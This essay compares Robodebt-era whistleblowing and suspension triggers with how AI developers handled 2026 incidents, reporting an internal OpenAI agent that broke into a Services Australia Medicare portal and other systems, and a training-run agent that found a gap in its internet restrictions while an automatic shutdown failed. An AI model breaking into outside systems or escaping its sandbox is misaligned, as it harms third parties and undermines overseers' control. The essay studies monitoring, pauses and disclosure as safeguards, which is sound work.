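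A stricter rule would give each serious warning a number and a deadline. A reviewer from outside the branch concerned would have to record whether the claim was true, false or unresolved, and what evidence they checked. When Taylor wrote that staff were ignoring evidence that no debt existed, the reviewer could have checked 20 of her files. A manager could still close the entry with a polite reply that didn't address the claim, so an auditor would need to review a sample of the closed warnings.

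This would take time, and some warnings would be mistaken or about ordinary workplace disputes. But the agency would have a record of every warning it received, right or wrong, and could use it to find out how often managers dismissed valid ones.

### Protection for people who speak up

Staff might not use any reporting channel if they expect to suffer for it. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, July 2026) covers the Federal Court claim brought by Jeannie-Marie Blake, the compliance officer who says she objected to averaging from the start. Blake alleges that she was mistreated at work, and that the mistreatment grew worse after she volunteered to give evidence to the Royal Commission in January 2023.

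She says that when she told a director she planned to testify, he warned her that she could lose her job if she wasn't telling the truth. She alleges that managers then checked more of her work than usual, and that her team leader said only that he had been told to do it. She stopped working at Services Australia in May 2023. She says that while she was absent, a superior raised the possibility of a warning, suspension or dismissal if she had breached the code of conduct.

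The Commonwealth is defending the claim and denies receiving her concerns about the lawfulness of Robodebt or any other Services Australia process. Neilson reported no reply to the allegations about what happened after she testified, and no court has ruled on them.

Even if the denial is correct, it suggests that such staff are hard to protect. According to Blake's claim, she objected that it was "wrong to average incomes" when customers earned different amounts each fortnight. A compliance officer might reasonably say this without knowing which section of the Act averaging breached. An agency that recognises only explicitly legal objections will miss warnings from the people who see the most files. Anyone who receives a complaint should have to ask whether the conduct it describes could be unlawful.

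Legal protection for federal whistleblowers was weak when the Royal Commission reported. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Boyle appeal loss demonstrates urgent need for whistleblower protection reform* (2024) argued that the prosecution of Richard Boyle, a former tax official, discouraged others from coming forward. The centre also represents Blake, so it is not neutral. In March 2026, The Point reported that the Australia Institute, a think tank, was still calling for a dedicated authority to protect whistleblowers.

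The Point also cited documents in which public servants admitted to witnessing at least 554 instances of corruption without reporting them. These included nepotism, fraud and conflicts of interest, so the figure does not show how many people would keep quiet about an unlawful calculation. Calculating how often witnesses stayed silent would also require knowing how many instances other staff reported.

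Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by the academic Zheng, which found that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. Withnell was already trying to restrict information in 2015, without such rewards, by marking emails "DO NOT FORWARD".

### What the numbers on internal reporting show

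The best-known statistical evidence on internal reporting comes from American companies. Business school professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the systems that employees at more than 900 listed companies could use to report problems such as harassment, theft, safety risks and false accounts. They summarised the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Pelletier's *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019) puts the data at nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 firms.

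Stubben and Welch took three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports, and compared them with later lawsuits and settlements. The figures below show the difference in those outcomes associated with a one standard deviation increase in use, which is roughly how far a typical company is from the average.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
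|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement costs | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

They found no evidence that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators. They argue that internal reports help managers deal with problems before the problems reach court. They also considered whether companies with worse problems have more internal reports and more lawsuits. In that case the two would rise together, but they found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits.

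But good management could produce the same pattern. Suppose well-run companies each receive 40 reports and 8 lawsuits, while badly run ones each receive 10 reports and 12 lawsuits. A researcher would find that companies with more reports had a third fewer lawsuits, even if the reports changed nothing. If a badly run company persuaded its staff to file 40 reports and ignored them all, it would still face 12 lawsuits. Stubben and Welch's results make this explanation plausible, because the active users were more profitable and, in the subsample where they could check, better governed.

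The source of the data is another reason for caution. NAVEX Global (2019), which administers the database and gave the researchers access to it, promoted the findings in a press release. The company benefits if employers value such systems, though this does not make the results wrong.

The findings may also not apply to a benefits agency. A company that mistreats its employees or investors risks being sued by people with lawyers, whereas Robodebt ran for more than three years before anyone challenged it in the Federal Court. An agency could test whether reporting channels work in government by introducing a duty to reply in randomly chosen offices and comparing how quickly those offices and the others corrected errors that an outside auditor later confirmed.

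The study does support the more modest conclusion that managers should not treat a low number of reports as proof that all is well. A branch with no complaints may have few problems, or its staff may have given up reporting them.

### A suspension trigger, worked through

None of the safeguards described so far requires a system to stop when its results are bad. The legal safeguards would also do little about a harmful but lawful scheme. Carney tested the reforms by imagining a programme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. If Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow income averaging, a lawyer could have approved the scheme, and someone who earned nothing while on benefit would still have received a demand for $2,893.80.

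A suspension trigger is a condition, written down in advance, under which an institution must stop using a system until someone has reviewed it. The Royal Commission did not recommend one, and the Australian pauses that Carney describes were voluntary. The following example is for a debt system like Robodebt.

1. Each month, an auditor from outside the branch that runs the system draws 200 debts at random from all those it raised.
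2. Officers recalculate each debt by hand from payslips, bank records or employers' payroll data, without seeing the original result.
3. They count a debt as an error if it was at least A$100 too high, or if they cannot find evidence to support it.
4. If there are ten or more errors (5 per cent of the sample), the agency stops raising new debts by that method and pauses recovery of existing ones.

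Suppose the agency considers an error rate of 2 per cent tolerable and 10 per cent unacceptable. If a proportion *p* of all debts is wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors among 200 is C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* debts from 200. The chance that the system keeps running is the sum of these probabilities for *k* from 0 to 9, and the chance that it stops is 1 minus that sum.

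| True error rate | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of a stop in one month | Chance of at least one stop in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 10 | 55% | 91% |
| 10% | 20 | 99.6% | More than 99.9% |

The trigger would almost certainly stop the bad system in the first month, and it would stop the tolerable one by chance about once in 11 years. A lower threshold would catch moderate problems sooner but cause more false alarms, and managers who have seen several false alarms may start overriding the rule automatically.

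Robodebt would have failed this test easily. The Royal Commission found that DHS officers had revised about 16 per cent of the cases in which the department raised a debt. If all those revisions counted as errors, a sample would contain 32 errors on average, and the chance of finding fewer than ten would be less than one in a million. DHS started the manual version in July 2015, so the first check could have stopped the scheme that August, almost a year before the online system opened.

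At three hours per debt, the checks would take 600 hours a month, the work of about four full-time officers. That is a small cost compared with the more than a billion dollars the government expected the measure to save.

About 60 per cent of the people in the 2015 pilot did not respond to DHS. If the auditor in step 3 dropped such cases for lack of evidence, the sample would leave out the people most likely to have an averaged debt. The officers have to work from the law and actual earnings, because if they followed the agency's instructions, they would repeat the averaging and find no errors.

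Human checkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked 3 per cent of correct debts as errors, a system with a true error rate of 2 per cent would appear to have a rate of about 5 per cent and would stop roughly every second month. A second officer should therefore confirm each error before it counts.

A 2 per cent error rate may also be less tolerable than it sounds. DHS planned a peak of 20,000 notifications a week, and about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in late 2016 led to a debt. At that rate, it would raise 16,000 debts a week, and a 2 per cent error rate would make 320 of them wrong. A 10 per cent error rate would produce 1,600 wrong debts a week, or almost 7,000 in the month before the first check. An agency should therefore run the test on a small group before expanding the program, and sample weekly while the program is growing fast.

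There may be good reasons to override a stop, for example if the errors came from one faulty data file that staff have since corrected. But the person who decides should not be the one responsible for delivering the scheme, as Golightly was when she rejected Harfield's proposal to declare a major incident. Under this rule, only the secretary of the department could override a stop, in a signed statement containing:

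- the number of errors in the sample and their apparent cause
- the reason for continuing
- an estimate of how many people would receive a wrong debt in the meantime
- an expiry date no more than 28 days away.

The secretary would have to send the statement to the minister and the Ombudsman the same day and publish it within a week. A second consecutive override would need the minister's written approval. The secretary and minister could still keep a bad system running, but they could not later claim that they had not been warned.

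An agency might weaken the test by redefining an error, removing difficult cases from the sample or raising the threshold after a bad month, so any such change should need the outside auditor's consent. DHS relaunched its scheme under new names in 2017 and 2018 but continued to average income. The trigger should therefore apply to the method of calculation, and a stop should remain in force even if the agency renames the programme.

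## 2025 to 2026: how AI developers and deployers handle early evidence of harm

The European Union has put something close to a suspension trigger into law, although without a numerical threshold. Its AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

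- monitor the system in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend it if there is reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider (whoever built it) and the national regulator without undue delay
- tell both of them immediately about a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

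The provider then has to report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare.

Robodebt might have fallen outside the EU AI Act. The Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing a yearly wage by 26, as Robodebt did, is such a rule. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city trained on past cases, fits the definition much better, but the city abandoned it after a pilot without being legally required to.

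For a system that the Act does cover, the deployer is the first to judge whether there is reason to suspend it. DHS's 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts would have been a strong reason. But Ryman and Britton believed that averaging was lawful and that reviews would correct mistakes, so they would probably have seen no need to stop. The Act's wording would be more useful afterwards, because a regulator could ask what the evidence gave officials reason to think rather than what they believed. An agency that builds its own software, as DHS did, is both provider and deployer, so the regulator is the only outsider it has to tell. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

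### Incident reports and whistleblowers in the United States

According to the AI news site TensorFeed, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

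A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

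SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned DHS twice, had no right to an update, and SB 53 would not have helped her because she worked for a government department and a false debt is not a catastrophe under the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to protect a wider group of employees and contractors who report AI dangers or breaches of federal law.

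In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, monitoring afterwards and a way to appeal. An agency without these safeguards must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum sets no error rate at which an agency must stop, so an agency could test and monitor a system properly and still keep using it despite poor results.

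| Rule | Who must act | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: suspension | Deployer | Reason to think normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Deployer, then provider | A death, a breach of fundamental-rights law or similar harm | Deployer immediately, provider within 15 days |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
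| US federal memorandum | Agency | Required safeguards are missing | By April 2026 |

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the former DHS. The website provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body.

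Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament that November, to reconstruct the response. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach in June. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It found the breach after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. That incident led staff to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. If OpenAI had caught the Medicare breach in June, it would have had a warning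 before the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The second delay is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI's security team already knew what had happened. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on a blog that follows such incidents, quotes this explanation and relays a Guardian report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's acting prime minister in early September. The minister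 said Altman did not mention the breach. The report does not establish whether Altman knew about it.

On 18 August, six days after the security team recorded the breach, OpenAI published its post on pacing model development. The post described the Hugging Face incident and called transparency important, but did not mention Australia. A company may have good reason to tell a victim before the public, since publicity could help other attackers, but OpenAI waited another three weeks to tell Services Australia.

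OpenAI then emailed five paragraphs to an inbox where the public could report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and started work on the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, the same day. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

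Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that colleagues had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that it would have been better to tell government officials directly, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. As with Taylor's message to the help desk, a serious problem went through a channel for routine ones. In this case, the recipients did investigate, and they confirmed the flaw within five days of the email.

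Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and told Altman he was disappointed with the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The government announced an investigation, set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it planned to introduce in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again at the October hearing, where Kwon said the company had made incident reporting immediate.

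According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the same hearing that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That is reassuring only if the review was thorough enough to detect such interactions, and outsiders could not judge that from the company's statement. OpenAI had not known of its own breach until it searched its old records.

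Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, examined how Services Australia protects the personal information of about 27.5 million people. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The auditors also found that it had not fully implemented the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on data matching, although ministers had reported almost all of its reforms as complete.

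SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and the published accounts do not describe the kind of deception that would make it a critical safety incident. Even if the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency office, not to the victim. If the 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been two weeks late.

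OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves room for doubt. The company wrote it partly to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, CIO Dive reported. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded much faster to the Hugging Face incident. It immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let work resume as staff checked each use. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

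The August post also described a rule that resembles a suspension trigger. If monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. DHS, by contrast, continued averaging for almost three years after its lawyers privately called the arguments for it weak in January 2017.

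On 20 September, OpenAI's staff appear to have missed that deadline by about two hours. An agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. These times come from OpenAI's account, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

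OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks of this work were acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about monitoring had held, but the one about internet access was false. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, while staff investigated and added two independent barriers.

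Writing down the assumptions made it easier to recognise that the case for continuing had failed. In DHS's 2015 Robodebt pilot, far fewer people responded than officials had assumed. But no document made the scheme's approval depend on the response rate, so officials could treat the result as a procedural detail. A comparable case for Robodebt would have stated the expected response rate and required DHS to stop and reconsider if the pilot contradicted it.

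OpenAI writes its own safety cases, and a safety case can omit an inconvenient assumption. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's wider procedures. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A central system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. This system could have shortened the September incident if staff had given the order promptly. DHS always had the means to stop averaging, and when its leaders finally decided to, they did so by emailing staff.

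Disclosure procedures have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary scheme under which the company investigates and publishes cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. The company published the first six reports with the scheme on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. This is better than Taylor's help desk because someone has to make a decision. But the scheme gives an employee who is overruled no outside body to appeal to.

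OpenAI said that strengthening its research systems had been very costly and had caused delays. Companies also have to consider that competitors may not pause at the same time. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders can test such an argument only if the company lets them see its evidence.

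In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of a risk claim by Anthropic. Anthropic had said in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave as intended.

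### What carries over from welfare agencies

Averaging worked the same way from 2015 to 2019, so evidence against it from the first year was still valid in the last. A company may replace an AI model several times over a similar period. By the time a warning reaches a senior manager, it may concern a version no longer in use. Managers can then answer almost any criticism by saying that the latest version fixes the problem, which will sometimes be true. The deployer can check by running the new version on the cases the old one got wrong, and on a fresh sample in case the update introduced other errors.

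The cause of an AI system's errors is also harder to find. Lawyers could object to Robodebt after reading a short description because one step in the calculation was wrong. A model trained on past cases may not have a single rule that a lawyer can reject, and Amsterdam could not tell from its pilot whether its model discriminated. Legal advice before launch is therefore less likely to be decisive, so deployers have to rely more on tests. They should not have to explain errors before acting on them, because a high rate of wrong decisions is itself a reason to stop.

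AI developers have an advantage in keeping records. OpenAI could search billions of old runs for break-ins, whereas DHS had not labelled the debts it had calculated by averaging. Monitoring can still be expensive. OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny.

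Logs also record only what a system did. If an AI system decides that someone owes a debt, the log may contain every document the system used, but it won't contain a payslip the system never obtained. A person would still have to find out what the recipient earned. Automation makes it easy to select 200 debts for checking, but it may save little of the work of checking them.

The sampling method for wrong debts would not work for rare break-ins. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in every million runs. A random sample of 200 runs would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of including a break-in. A reviewer would need to examine about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A developer therefore has to screen every run automatically, and should suspend the activity after a single confirmed break-in, because waiting for ten, as in the debt example,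 would allow nine more.

Victims may also be unable to report harm because they do not know about it. People who received Robodebt notices knew that the government was demanding money, even if they did not know how it had calculated the sum, so they could complain, appeal or talk to a journalist. Services Australia, by contrast, learned about the break-in from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. When the only evidence of harm is in the developer's records, appeal rights and complaint counts cannot provide an early warning. The developer needs a deadline for telling the people affected, counted from when its staff first have credible evidence, even if their investigation is unfinished.
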